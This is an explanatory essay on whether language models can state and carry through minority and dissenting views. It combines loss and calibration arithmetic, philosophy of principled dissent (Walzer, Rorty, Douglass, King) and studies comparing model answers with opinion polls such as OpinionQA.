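# Whether language models can represent and complete minority and dissenting viewpoints

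## How language models complete text, and why dissent is a test case

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text by assigning a probability to every word that could come next in a passage. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their makers have trained further to hold conversations, and people use them to draft arguments, summarise debates and stand in for survey respondents. These tasks often involve views that few people hold, but models learn from human writing, most of which expresses majority views. Dissent therefore tests whether a model can describe a minority view accurately, and work out what a dissenter would conclude about a new case, without reverting to the majority's answer.

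### Predicting the next word

Given the text so far, called the *context*, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. These probabilities add up to one and depend on the context, so together they are called a conditional distribution. To write, a program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Each choice therefore affects the ones after it. If the first sentence of an essay happens to argue against eating meat, later sentences will tend to do the same, because most essays stay on one side.

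In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and compare the probabilities it gives at each position with the word the author wrote. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. It is 0 nats for a word given a probability of 100%, 2.303 for 10% and 4.605 for 1%. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce the average loss. A model that has had only this training is a *base model*. It performs *pattern completion*, which means it produces the next words, or the next action, by continuing what the context makes likely.

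### Why prediction training keeps the minority

Suppose that many writers have begun a sentence with "Eating meat is morally", and that 90% of them continued with "acceptable" (A) and 10% with "wrong" (B). If a model gives A the probability *q* and B the remaining 1 − *q*, its expected loss is −0.9 ln *q* − 0.1 ln(1 − *q*). This loss grows without bound as *q* approaches 1, so a good predictor should not put all its probability on A.

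| Model's probabilities for A and B | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.693 |
| 80% / 20% | 0.362 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.325 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.470 |
| 99.9% / 0.1% | 0.692 |
| 100% / 0% | infinite |

The average loss is lowest at exactly 90/10, where the slope −0.9/*q* + 0.1/(1 − *q*) is zero. Moving from 90% to 99% lowers the loss by about a tenth of a nat each time a writer says A, but raises it by 2.3 nats each time a writer says B, as one in ten does. A model that gives the minority view only 0.1% has about the same average loss as one that gives each view 50%.

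The same holds for any set of frequencies. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) writes the loss as a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution lies from that of the data. In the example, the constant is 0.325, which no model can avoid because the writers disagree. The divergence at 99/1 is the remaining 0.145. Training can reduce only the divergence, which reaches zero when the model reproduces the writers' split.

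According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the optimal base model matches its training distribution, but reaching this optimum would take a prohibitively large amount of data. Most contexts occur only once in the training data, so a real model has to estimate the split between possible continuations from similar contexts.

*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared people's answers with the probabilities from Pythia, a family of small base models. It used 3,085 unfinished English sentences, each of which at least 100 people had completed with one word. ("He hated bees and feared encountering a ..." drew *hive*, *swarm*, *bee*, *nest* and *wasp*.) Larger models fitted the human shares better, but even the best, with 2.8 billion parameters, showed a correlation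 of only 0.49 with them. Its probabilities were reasonably accurate on average for words that one person in a hundred gave, but were only about 0.25 for words that three people in four gave. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia, 2024) also found that GPT2, BLOOM and ChatGPT reproduced human variation in this task rather poorly. Both studies concern single words in short sentences rather than moral or political opinion, and neither tested a recent large model. They do show that an actual model may miss a 90/10 split by a wide margin.

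Newer models look better on a related test. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families factual questions, sampled many answers to each and grouped the answers by meaning. They then checked whether the models were calibrated, meaning that when 70% of a model's answers agree, the common answer is right about 70% of the time. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence roughly were. They argue that if a model were regularly overconfident, a simple correction would lower its loss, so training should already have made that correction. The same reasoning suggests that a base model should not regularly give the 10% view in the 90/10 case a probability of 1%.

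This evidence is only suggestive, because calibration concerns how often answers are right, and moral questions have no answer key. Calibration is also a weaker property than matching the distribution of text. Kalai and colleagues note that a model could pass their calibration test by assigning equal probability to every possible text, without learning anything about who writes what. Even a model that matched the text perfectly would give more weight to a small group that publishes a great deal than to a large group that publishes little.

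### Losing the minority, and getting it back

A model can assign the right probabilities to A and B and still never produce B, depending on how the program picks words. Suppose the model gives "acceptable" a 90% probability and "wrong" 10%. If the program draws at random according to those probabilities, about ten in every hundred completions will say "wrong". If it always takes the most likely word, a method called greedy decoding, all hundred will say "acceptable", even though the model is the same.

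Many programs work in between, using a setting called *temperature*. At temperature 1 the program uses the probabilities as they are, and lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between them. At 0.8 the 90/10 split becomes about 94/6, and at 0.5 it becomes almost 99/1. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports that, in tests on real models, temperatures below 1 made the output less varied and raised the loss on human text.

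Context can instead make a minority view the most likely completion. Take 1,000 of the writers, of whom 100 say that eating meat is wrong. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 subscribe to an animal-rights magazine, and that 80 of those subscribers say "wrong", compared with 20 of the other 900. If the context mentions the subscription, the probability of "wrong" rises from 10% to 80%, and even a program that always picks the most likely word will write it. The model needs no retraining for this, because "what do people say?" and "what do people like this say?" are different contexts with different distributions.

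A *persona prompt* exploits this by describing, before a question, the person the model is to answer as, such as a subscriber to that magazine or a retired farmer in Kansas. Other kinds of context have a similar effect, such as a title, an opening paragraph that already argues for B, or a quotation from a known dissenter. How likely a model is to express a view therefore depends less on how rare the view is in the population than on whether the training text represented enough people of the described kind and whether the description identifies them.

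Most people, however, use assistants rather than base models. Assistants have gone through *preference training*, which makes a model favour the answers that human or automated raters prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training shifts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Prediction training rewards a model for matching how often writers give each answer, but both of these methods reward it for giving the answers raters prefer. If raters usually prefer A, their ratings give the model no incentive to answer B one time in ten.

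The measurements match expectations. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), reinforcement learning concentrated the probabilities for the first word of an answer on fewer candidates, and the answers grew more alike as training went on. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests, lost the calibration that base models had. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats this as the general pattern and notes that calibration suffers even when accuracy improves. The cause is less settled. Earlier researchers had tested instruction-tuned models only in the chat format, so *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) raises the possibility that the format is partly responsible.

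The base model still matters because later training starts from it. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) describes next-word prediction as setting the distribution from which reinforcement learning begins, and so limiting what it explores. If the base model almost never produces a view, raters will seldom see it and so will seldom be able to reward it.

### Human conduct as pattern completion

The arithmetic so far concerns words. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, extend the idea to conduct, and to people. They propose to model a human being as an actor with something like a language model in the brain, who decides what to do by predicting what a person like that would do. Following the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, they describe the decision as if it answered three questions:

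1. What sort of situation am I in?
2. What sort of person am I?
3. What do people like me do when they are in situations like this one?

The answers to the first two questions go into the context for the third, and the actor carries out the third answer. Leibo and colleagues do not claim that people silently recite these questions. The model also does not need a quantity, such as reward or utility, that the actor tries to maximise.

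In their example, a woman called Alice is hungry, likes apples and sees an apple and a banana on the table. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden has the same effect here, but it would also affect many other situations involving apples. As with the magazine subscribers, only the context differs between versions, and the prediction network stays the same.

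Leibo and colleagues then assume, for simplicity, that although each person's network is shaped by their own history, adults who share a culture and language differ so little that most would complete a given context in the same way. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), a newer statement of the theory, limits this assumption to customary situations. In those situations, the average network can stand in for anyone's, and people differ mainly in what they remember. The assumption makes models easier to build, but neither paper tests it. It is plausible for queuing or for how loudly to talk in a library, but much less obvious for questions that divide a society.

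People who defy the norms around them seem to break the pattern. For example, an official might refuse a bribe in a town where every other official takes them, even though he understands the situation, his position in it, and what someone like him normally does. Leibo and colleagues describe lone deviation from an established convention as a low-probability completion, and they explain changes in norms mainly by many people shifting together. Random sampling would occasionally produce a refusal, but only by chance. The official has a reason, so he will refuse again tomorrow and would presumably object to a rigged tender on the same ground. Perhaps his context differs from his colleagues' in a way that makes refusal the likely continuation for him, such as a religious upbringing or a principle he took seriously at school. Or perhaps pattern completion cannot account for him. The same doubt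 applies to a language model. It might reproduce the dissent that people have already written down and still be unable to reach a dissenting conclusion from reasons.

### Stating, carrying through and holding a view

Arguments about whether language models can represent dissenting views often treat three abilities as one, although each calls for different evidence. *Stating* a view means setting out the position and its grounds so that its adherents would recognise them. For the view that eating meat is wrong, a model would have to give the arguments vegetarians actually make, not the versions their opponents like to rebut. *Carrying a view through* means applying it to cases the prompt did not mention, such as leather shoes, meat grown from cells in a factory, or feeding a cat. A model that states the view well but then gives the average person's answer about the cat, with no reason a vegetarian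 would accept, has not carried it through. *Holding* a view means being convinced of it and standing by it when the context changes and when other people push back.

To represent and complete a minority viewpoint, a language model has to state the view and carry it through, and researchers can check both from what it writes. Whether the model holds the view raises further questions about whether models have beliefs at all, and a persona prompt does little to answer them. For example, an assistant that argues as a vegetarian while the prompt describes one may have stated the view and carried it through perfectly well, even if it recommends a steak once the description is removed.

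The 90/10 calculation mostly helps explain how a model can state a minority view. It shows why a base model should retain what a minority has written, roughly in proportion to its share of the training text. But the model can still get facts wrong when they rarely appear in that text. Kalai and colleagues show that for arbitrary facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, the rate at which a base model invents answers should be at least the share of those facts that occur only once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays occur once, the model should be expected to make up at least a fifth. The founders, dates and pamphlets of a tiny movement are facts of this kind, so a model may give the movement's argument correctly but attribute it to a person who never existed.

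Frequencies in the training text give less guidance when a model has to carry a viewpoint through to a new case. If nobody has written down what a small sect thinks about factory-grown meat, for example, the text contains no frequency for the model to preserve. The model can get such a case right only if it has learned how the sect's members reason from one case to the next, which is more general than the sentences they have written.

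## Minority views, dissent and principled dissent

A *minority view* is one held by fewer than half of a stated population. The population matters because a view can be rare in one and common in another. In 1850, few Americans favoured the immediate abolition of slavery, but nearly every member of an abolitionist society did. When a question has more than two answers, every answer can be a minority view. If 40% of a town want to keep a tax, 35% want to cut it and 25% want to scrap it, a model that always gives the most common answer will give one that 60% of residents disagree with.

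*Dissent* means rejecting a norm, practice or decision that prevails in a group. How many people hold a view does not determine whether it is dissent. People who prefer Haydn to Mozart are probably in a minority, but their preference is not dissent because no norm governs the choice. A dissenter can also express a view that most of the group privately holds. Suppose every official in a town accepts bribes except one. Seven in ten officials privately detest the custom, but each believes the others are content with it. The official who refuses bribes is a dissenter, even though most of his colleagues share his view.

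*Principled dissent* means rejecting a prevailing practice for reasons that the dissenter would apply to other cases too, even when those reasons require her to side with the majority. This excludes contrarians, who oppose whatever most people favour. Suppose a committee supports a new road, and one member objects that it would destroy a wood. If the committee turns against the road, a contrarian will start to defend it, but a member who cares about the wood will agree with the committee. She will object again if the committee then proposes a car park on the same wood.

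Principled dissent does not require a good principle. Before the American Civil War, many Southern politicians opposed federal interference with slavery, arguing that each state should govern itself. But when Northern states passed laws to obstruct the recapture of people who had escaped slavery, many Southern politicians demanded that the federal government override those laws. Their appeal to states' rights was not principled, because they dropped it when it protected someone else. A slaveholder who defended the Northern laws on the same ground would have been principled, however bad his view of slavery.

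### Minorities of number and minorities of power

People also use "minority" for a group with little power, regardless of its size. Women make up about half of most populations, but for most of history they could not vote or hold office. Billionaires are few, but they are not a minority in this sense. A third kind of minority is people who disagree with most of their own group, whatever that group's size or power.

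South Africa under apartheid had minority views, dissent and principled dissent. The Afrikaners who dominated the government were a small part of the population, and the Black majority had no vote in national elections. The Afrikaner novelist André Brink opposed apartheid, as did most South Africans but only a minority of Afrikaners. Michael Walzer (1985), in *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, quotes Brink's complaint that the establishment treated Afrikaner dissidents as traitors even though they were fighting for the best of their own heritage. A model could correctly describe what most Afrikaners and most Black South Africans thought and still leave out Afrikaner dissidents like Brink.

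To represent a dissenter accurately, a model has to get her reasons right as well as her conclusion. An Amish mother who wants her daughter to attend high school holds a view that almost every other American shares. A model might give her the usual American reasons, such as a career and independence, when her own come from scripture. But Walzer suggests that small and beleaguered communities give their internal critics fewer ideas to draw on, so an Amish critic might have to appeal to Protestantism in general or to American liberalism. We can only tell which of these describes her if we know about actual Amish dissenters.

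### How people react to moral rebels

Psychologists who study principled dissenters call them *moral rebels*. *An Exploration of Moral Rebelliousness with Adolescents and Young Adults* (2013) defines them as people who follow their own moral convictions despite social pressure to comply. In that research, adolescents' ratings of their own tendency to rebel agreed somewhat with those of their peers and teachers, which suggests the tendency is stable enough for others to notice.

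*The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008) reports four experiments on how people react to those who rebel on principle. In one, some participants made a speech against their own opinions and others took no part in the task. Each then rated a person who had either agreed to make the speech or refused on principle. Participants who had made the speech liked the refuser less than the person who complied, but those who had taken no part preferred the refuser.

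Another experiment asked participants to play detective in a burglary. The researchers gave them three suspects, two of them white, and wrote the descriptions so that the evidence pointed to the third, a Black man. Participants then saw a form that another participant had supposedly filled in. On some forms this person had accused the Black suspect. On others he or she had refused to choose and called the task offensive. Observers rated the same forms before choosing a suspect themselves. The average ratings, as Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)* reports them, were:

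| Who gave the rating | Rating of the peer who accused | Rating of the peer who refused |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who had already accused the Black suspect | 0.50 | −0.67 |
| Observers | 0.12 | 0.98 |

The analysis included only 49 people, and neither row is convincing by itself. If participants liked the two peers equally, chance would produce a gap as large as the top row's about 10% of the time and one as large as the bottom row's about 21% of the time. The contrast between the rows is somewhat stronger evidence, since chance would produce one that large 4% of the time. A third experiment, with 117 men, again found that those who had accused the suspect preferred the peer who did the same, by 1.63 to 0.53. It also suggested that they did so because they expected the rebel to look down on them. In the fourth experiment, participants who had first written for eight minutes about a quality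 they valued in themselves no longer rejected the rebel.

*Resenting moral rebels* (Reinhart, 2017) describes how other researchers later repeated the fourth experiment online with 75 people. Participants again rated the rebel lower, by 0.27 to 0.98, but neither this difference nor the effect of writing about oneself reached the usual standard of significance. Monin objected that the replicators had replaced his writing exercise with a short online question. Replication Index argues that the original results are suspiciously close to the threshold for significance, and that the replication was too small to detect an effect of ordinary size. The effect is in the same direction each time, but its size is uncertain, and most of the evidence comes from a single scenario about an imaginary burglary. Research on workplaces is also divided. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) note that some of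 it suggests that people who object on moral grounds win approval because they reaffirm the group's shared values.

People who went along with a practice often wrote the surviving descriptions of those who refused. If the finding holds, these descriptions are likely to be less flattering than an outsider's, and a language model that learns from them may portray a dissenter as self-righteous because the people describing him felt accused.

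### Repeating a recorded tradition

Someone who dissents from the majority in his country may be conforming to a smaller group. A Quaker in Philadelphia who condemned slavery in 1850 disagreed with most of his country, but he did not have to work out the view for himself. His yearly meeting, the regional assembly that governed Quaker congregations, had barred its members from owning slaves in 1776, and he could take his arguments from a century of pamphlets and minutes. Quakers were required to share his opinion of slavery, but they disagreed about whether to campaign alongside people of other faiths, and in Indiana they split over that question in 1843.

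Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who had seen slavery in Barbados, had few earlier objections to repeat when he opposed it in the 1730s. Some of the leading Quakers in Philadelphia owned slaves. Four men in nearby Germantown had petitioned against slavery in 1688, but the yearly meeting had set their petition aside. At the yearly meeting in 1738, Lay stood up and ran a sword through a hollow book in which he had hidden a bladder of red juice, which splashed the people near him like blood. The Quakers disowned him, although he argued from principles they already professed, that Christians should treat others as they wish to be treated and should take no part in violence. On the same principles, he refused to eat meat or use anything that enslaved people had made.

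Both men could have written "slavery is a sin", and a reader could not tell from the sentence alone how its author had reached it. The man of 1850 could have copied it from a book, whereas Lay had to see that his community's beliefs about violence condemned something the community did. A language model trained on modern text is always in the later man's position on slavery, because its training text includes the writings of Lay and his successors and what historians have written about them.

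A person who repeats a tradition can still dissent on principle. If the Philadelphian refused to wear slave-grown cotton and objected to forced labour elsewhere, he applied his reasons to other cases, as Lay did. Whether dissent is principled is a separate question from how the person came to it, and most people who dissent on principle probably learned the principle and its application together from someone else.

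### Turning a shared principle against a shared practice

Walzer argues that most social critics work as Lay did. His *connected critic* is a member of a society who argues with fellow members by appealing to standards they already accept. He contrasts this with the common picture of the critic as an outsider who has shed his society's loyalties and judges it by universal standards, like an imperial judge in a colony. He quotes the Italian novelist Ignazio Silone, who says that a revolutionary begins by taking seriously what his teachers taught him and then notices that society ignores it.

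In such an argument, the critic names a principle that the majority professes, shows that it applies to one of the majority's practices, and then refutes the excuse that has let people accept both. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, followed these steps in *What to the Slave Is the Fourth of July?* (1852), a speech to a women's anti-slavery society in Rochester, New York. He took his principles from the Declaration of Independence and asked whether they extended to the people he represented. The obvious excuse was that enslaved people were not fully human. Douglass replied that slaveholders did not believe this themselves. He pointed out that Virginia punished a Black man with death for seventy-two crimes, only two of which carried the same penalty for a white man, and nobody punishes a creature for crimes unless they think it responsible for its acts. He added that Southern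 states made it a crime to teach slaves to read, while no state had such a law about cattle.

Douglass extended the method to the Constitution, which he called a "glorious liberty document" when properly interpreted.

Douglass broke with William Lloyd Garrison, the best-known white abolitionist, over whether the Constitution supported their cause against slavery. Garrison condemned it as a bargain with slaveholders.

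Martin Luther King made a similar argument in his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), addressed to eight white clergymen who had called his demonstrations unwise and untimely. They asked how he could urge the South to obey the Supreme Court's ruling against segregated schools while breaking other laws himself. King answered that any law is unjust if a majority imposes it on a minority without being bound by it, or if it falls on people who had no vote in making it. A rule that marchers need a permit is fine in itself, he wrote, but becomes unjust when a city uses it to preserve segregation. He applied the same reasoning to other countries, writing that he would have broken the law to help Jews in Hitler's Germany and would have urged people in a Communist country to disobey laws against religion. His dissent is principled in the sense defined above because his readers could work out what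 he would think about a law he had never mentioned.

Walzer argues that a society's own standards contain the means to criticise it, and he borrows part of his explanation from Marx and the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci. Rulers who want willing obedience have to claim that they serve everyone, so they adopt ideals that go beyond what they intend to deliver. The French revolutionaries used "equality" mainly to mean equality before the law and careers open to talent, but the word could mean more, and socialists later used it against the middle class that had made it popular. Gramsci describes the critic as taking an idea that was secondary in the old outlook and making it central to a new one. Walzer finds the same method in John Locke's case for religious toleration. Protestants already believed that only sincere faith saves, and Locke concluded from this that forcing people to worship cannot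 save them.

However, the principle does not settle how it should be applied. Five years after Douglass's speech, Chief Justice Roger Taney read the same Declaration and held in the *Dred Scott* case that its framers had never meant to include Black people. Walzer accepts that such disputes have no final proof, and that workers may decide that the equality they already have is enough.

A more serious objection is that some critics reject their society's standards altogether. Walzer discusses the Bolsheviks, who brought to Russia a theory with no Russian roots, and Freud, who attacked sexual morality on the basis of a new psychology when he could have appealed to liberal ideas of freedom. He also discusses Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who judged every act by the pleasure and pain it causes and often reached conclusions that ordinary people would not recognise as moral. Walzer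 replies that such criticism tends towards manipulation and force, because the critic cannot persuade people in terms they accept. That may be a good reason to distrust these critics, but it does not show that they are rare or always wrong, and Walzer does not exclude them from his definition of social criticism.

He observes that most of Bentham's utilitarian followers are frightened by the strangeness of their own arguments and adjust the calculation until it agrees with what everyone thinks. A language model that starts from a utilitarian premise and arrives at the conventional answer might be making the same adjustment instead of carrying the view through. But utilitarian premises do sometimes support conventional answers, so a reader has to check the steps to tell whether the model has reasoned badly.

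### Describing a wrong that has no name yet

Douglass and King could state their complaints in words their audiences understood. The American philosopher Richard Rorty (1990), in *Feminism and Pragmatism*, argues this is sometimes impossible. He uses the term *logical space* for the range of things people can say and expect others to take seriously. Rorty thinks this space has to grow, whereas many philosophers assume it is already large enough for every moral truth. In his view, people cannot recognise an assumption as an assumption until its denial sounds plausible. Until then, even the victims of an injustice may regard it as their fate.

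He draws on the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, who discusses a court ruling that let a state exclude women from jobs as prison guards because prisoners might rape them. She argues that the judges treated the danger as a fact about women and did not consider that the conditions producing it could change. An appeal to equal treatment did not help, because the court saw men and women as being in different situations.

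A case from 1975 shows how a new term can change this. Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University because a professor kept groping her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she could only give "personal reasons" for leaving, and the authorities turned her down. Women who met to discuss her case found that many of them had similar stories, and they settled on the name "sexual harassment". People could already describe each of the acts as flirting, rudeness or, at worst, assault, but the new term grouped them as a single wrong that an employer had a duty to prevent.

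Rorty would expect the meetings to matter as much as the phrase. He argues that someone who describes the world in a wholly new way cannot tell alone whether she is a heroine or a maniac, so she needs a group that uses the new language with her. He compares feminist groups to the early Christians in the catacombs and to the workingmen who met to discuss Tom Paine's pamphlets. If such a group succeeds, language that once sounded mad spreads until it is ordinary and schools teach it to children.

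Rorty accepts an uncomfortable consequence of this account, which is that a new moral vocabulary can make cruelty sound reasonable as easily as it can expose it. He lists the Nazis alongside the early Christians and the early socialists as people who tried to bring about new possibilities through new ways of speaking. He denies that there is any neutral standard for judging between these vocabularies. The philosopher Sabina Lovibond, whom he criticises in the lecture, thinks that feminists need one. In a passage he quotes, she calls it arbitrary to work for sexual equality without believing that inequality as such disfigures society. She answered him in *Feminism and pragmatism* (2010), questioning whether his philosophy suits feminism at all.

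Some of Rorty's examples also resemble Douglass's method. Olympe de Gouges applied the French revolutionaries' declaration of rights to women, and even radical men thought her crazy. In the 1920s, Canadian feminists argued that the word "persons" in a law about who could become a senator included women. The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed, reasoning that nobody had ever read the word that way, but a higher court in London overruled it. These women used existing words and an accepted principle, but their audience could not yet see the application as sensible. Whether someone is applying an old principle or creating a new description thus depends partly on what listeners are ready to accept.

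It is also unclear whether a new description counts as principled dissent when someone first proposes it. Rorty holds that inventive uses of language can cause people to change their beliefs without giving them reasons to. A principled dissenter needs reasons that also apply to other cases. The term "sexual harassment" met that requirement once people could use it to identify the same wrong in a factory, an army or a school, and to explain why an unwelcome but harmless dinner invitation did not qualify.

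### What a language model would have to do

A model that repeats a recorded tradition only has to state it accurately, and researchers can check this against the documents. For the Quaker of 1850, the model would have to give his religious reasons without replacing them with modern talk of human rights or adding the doubts of a moderate who disagreed with him. Pattern completion should be enough where the training text contains plenty of the tradition, so success is weak evidence that the model can reason its way to dissent.

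Whether a model can turn a shared principle against a shared practice is harder to test, because the conclusion may already be in its training text. Researchers could choose a practice that the training text does not criticise, such as a very recent one or the custom of an invented society, or they could train a model only on text from before the criticism appeared, such as Quaker writing from before 1688. The model would have to find the conflict between principle and practice without a hint that one exists. It should also approve of practices that the principle permits, since a model that condemned everything would find every real conflict by accident. Researchers could also change which side the prompt describes as the majority. If the model is reasoning from the principle rather than simply opposing the majority, its verdict should stay the same.

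If a wrong has no name, the model would have to describe it in a way that separates harmful cases from the harmless ones that existing words group with them. Given Wood's story and others like it, but no text from after 1974, it might propose a category that covers them and leaves out ordinary flirtation. Other people would then have to be able to apply the category to new cases and agree about most of them, and people who had suffered the wrong would have to recognise it. A researcher could measure that agreement within weeks, but it might take a generation to find out whether the description changes what people count as an injustice, as Rorty's account requires.

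## Whose opinions a model gives by default

When a prompt asks for an opinion without saying whose, the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers are its default opinion distribution. The model is *representative* of a population to the extent that these probabilities match the shares of people who give each answer. The 90/10 calculation suggests that a base model should keep some of a population's disagreement and that preference training might remove it. Researchers can check this against opinion polls, which record how thousands of people answered the same questions.

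### Giving a model an opinion poll

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison of this kind. Its dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran between 2017 and 2021. The questions range from gun laws and race to whether people trust their spouse with money. Each poll had about 2,500 to 10,000 respondents, and Pew recorded their age, income, religion, party and other details. The researchers could therefore calculate how answers to each question were distributed across the whole sample and within each of 60 groups, such as Democrats, Mormons or widowed people.

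They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company. Four were base models, and the other five had gone through further training to follow instructions or satisfy human raters. All nine are now obsolete, but later researchers still use the method, which takes four steps for each question:

1. Show the model the question, the options labelled with letters, and the word "Answer:".
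2. Read the probability that the model gives each letter as the next token, without letting it write anything.
3. Set aside the option of refusing to answer, and rescale the other probabilities so that they add up to one.
4. Measure how far the result lies from the split among people.

Santurkar and colleagues give an example in which a model answers a question about how much easy access to guns contributes to gun violence. The model's probabilities, rescaled to total 100% across the four answers, are 55% for "a great deal", 45% for "a fair amount", and less than one in 500,000 each for "not too much" and "not at all".

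The last step uses the Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the options into account. If everyone in a poll answered "a great deal", a model that answered "a fair amount" would be closer to them than one that answered "not at all". To calculate the distance, imagine the probability on each option as a pile of earth. The distance is the least work it takes to turn one row of piles into the other, where work means the amount of earth moved times the number of options it crosses. With *N* options the distance can be at most *N* − 1, so the researchers define

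alignment = 1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (*N* − 1)

and average it over all the questions. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means that the model and the people are at opposite ends of every scale.

Suppose people split 40/30/20/10 over the four answers about guns. If a model puts all its probability on "a great deal", then to match people's answers, 30% of it has to move one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps. The distance is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1, and the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The table gives some other models' scores on the same question.

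| Model's probabilities for the four answers | Distance | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 40 / 30 / 20 / 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 0 / 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 0 / 0 / 0 / 100 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

A model that spreads its probability evenly across the answers scores 0.83, while one that correctly identifies the most common answer and gives only that scores 0.67. A model that has learned nothing about guns or people can therefore score higher than one that predicts the most common view but leaves out the others.

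### How the nine models scored

Santurkar and colleagues found that none of the models matched the American public well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

The models also differed in which groups they matched best. The table compares davinci, a base model from OpenAI, with text-davinci-003, a model of the same size that OpenAI had trained on human feedback.

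| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.770 | 0.698 |

Like the other base models, davinci was closest to moderates and people on low incomes. OpenAI's tuned models moved towards liberals, graduates and richer people. But text-davinci-003 scored lower than davinci with every group in the table, including liberals, so it moved closer to liberals only relative to other groups.

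The researchers also list people over 65, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services as groups that all the models matched poorly. The differences are small. For example, davinci scored 0.777 with widowed people and 0.795 with people who had never married. The researchers' tables also do not show a poor match with frequent attenders for every model. All four base models matched people who attend services more than once a week slightly better than people who never attend, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.689 with the frequent attenders and 0.700 with those who never attend. OpenAI reported that almost none of the people who rated answers for a related model were over 65, which might explain the age gap. Santurkar and colleagues do not claim that it does, because OpenAI has not published who rated the answers for the models it sold.

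A simpler explanation for text-davinci-003's low scores is that on most questions it gave one answer a probability above 99%, even where people disagreed widely. For example, it put Joe Biden's approval above 99%, though his approval was not that high even among Democrats. To test whether the model was reproducing the most common view of some group, the researchers exaggerated each group's real answers on contentious topics until nearly everyone in the group gave its most common answer. Text-davinci-003 resembled the exaggerated versions of liberals and moderates more than the real ones. Putting nearly all probability on the most common answer is called *modal collapse*. As in the gun example, a model can choose a group's most common answer every time and still score badly with that group.

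Calling such a model liberal would also hide some variation between subjects. On religion, text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives.

### Answering the letter instead of the question

The strongest objection to these results is that a model may respond to the letter "A" rather than to the answer printed beside it. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner tested 43 models, from small base models to GPT-4, on 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. About half of people answer "male" when asked their sex, but nearly everyone says no when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. The base models spread their answers about equally widely on both questions, and the spread depended mainly on the size of the model, which suggests that they were not responding to what the questions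 said.

The researchers then asked each question with its options in many different orders. All the models favoured whichever answer was labelled "A", and the smaller ones chose it almost regardless of the question. To remove this effect, the researchers averaged each answer's probability over all the orders. A model that always picks A, for example, would average 50/50 between "male" and "female", because each comes first half the time. After this correction, the base models gave nearly equal probability to every answer, whatever their size and whatever the question. The tuned models' answers varied more from one question to another, but they were still closer to an even spread than to the American population's answers. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but it was closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

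A model that spreads its answers evenly can appear to represent some groups better than others, although it has no information about any of them. If it gives each answer 25%, it scores 0.83 with the group that split 40/30/20/10 on guns and 0.65 with another that split 70/20/5/5. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern when they repeated their analysis on OpinionQA's own polls. Among the income, political and religious groups, people on low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics gave the most evenly spread answers, and base models had seemed to represent these groups best. People over 65 and widowed people gave the least evenly spread answers in their categories, and models had seemed to represent them poorly.

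OpinionQA therefore does not establish that base models reflect the views of poorer Americans, or that they underrepresent the views of old people because old people write less of the internet. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their test with the answer options shuffled and found that the rankings hardly changed. But they used only one random order per question, so this check cannot show that the models' answers depended on the questions. With shuffled options, a model that always chose A would give a random answer each time, and the score would favour groups whose answers cluster in the middle of the scale.

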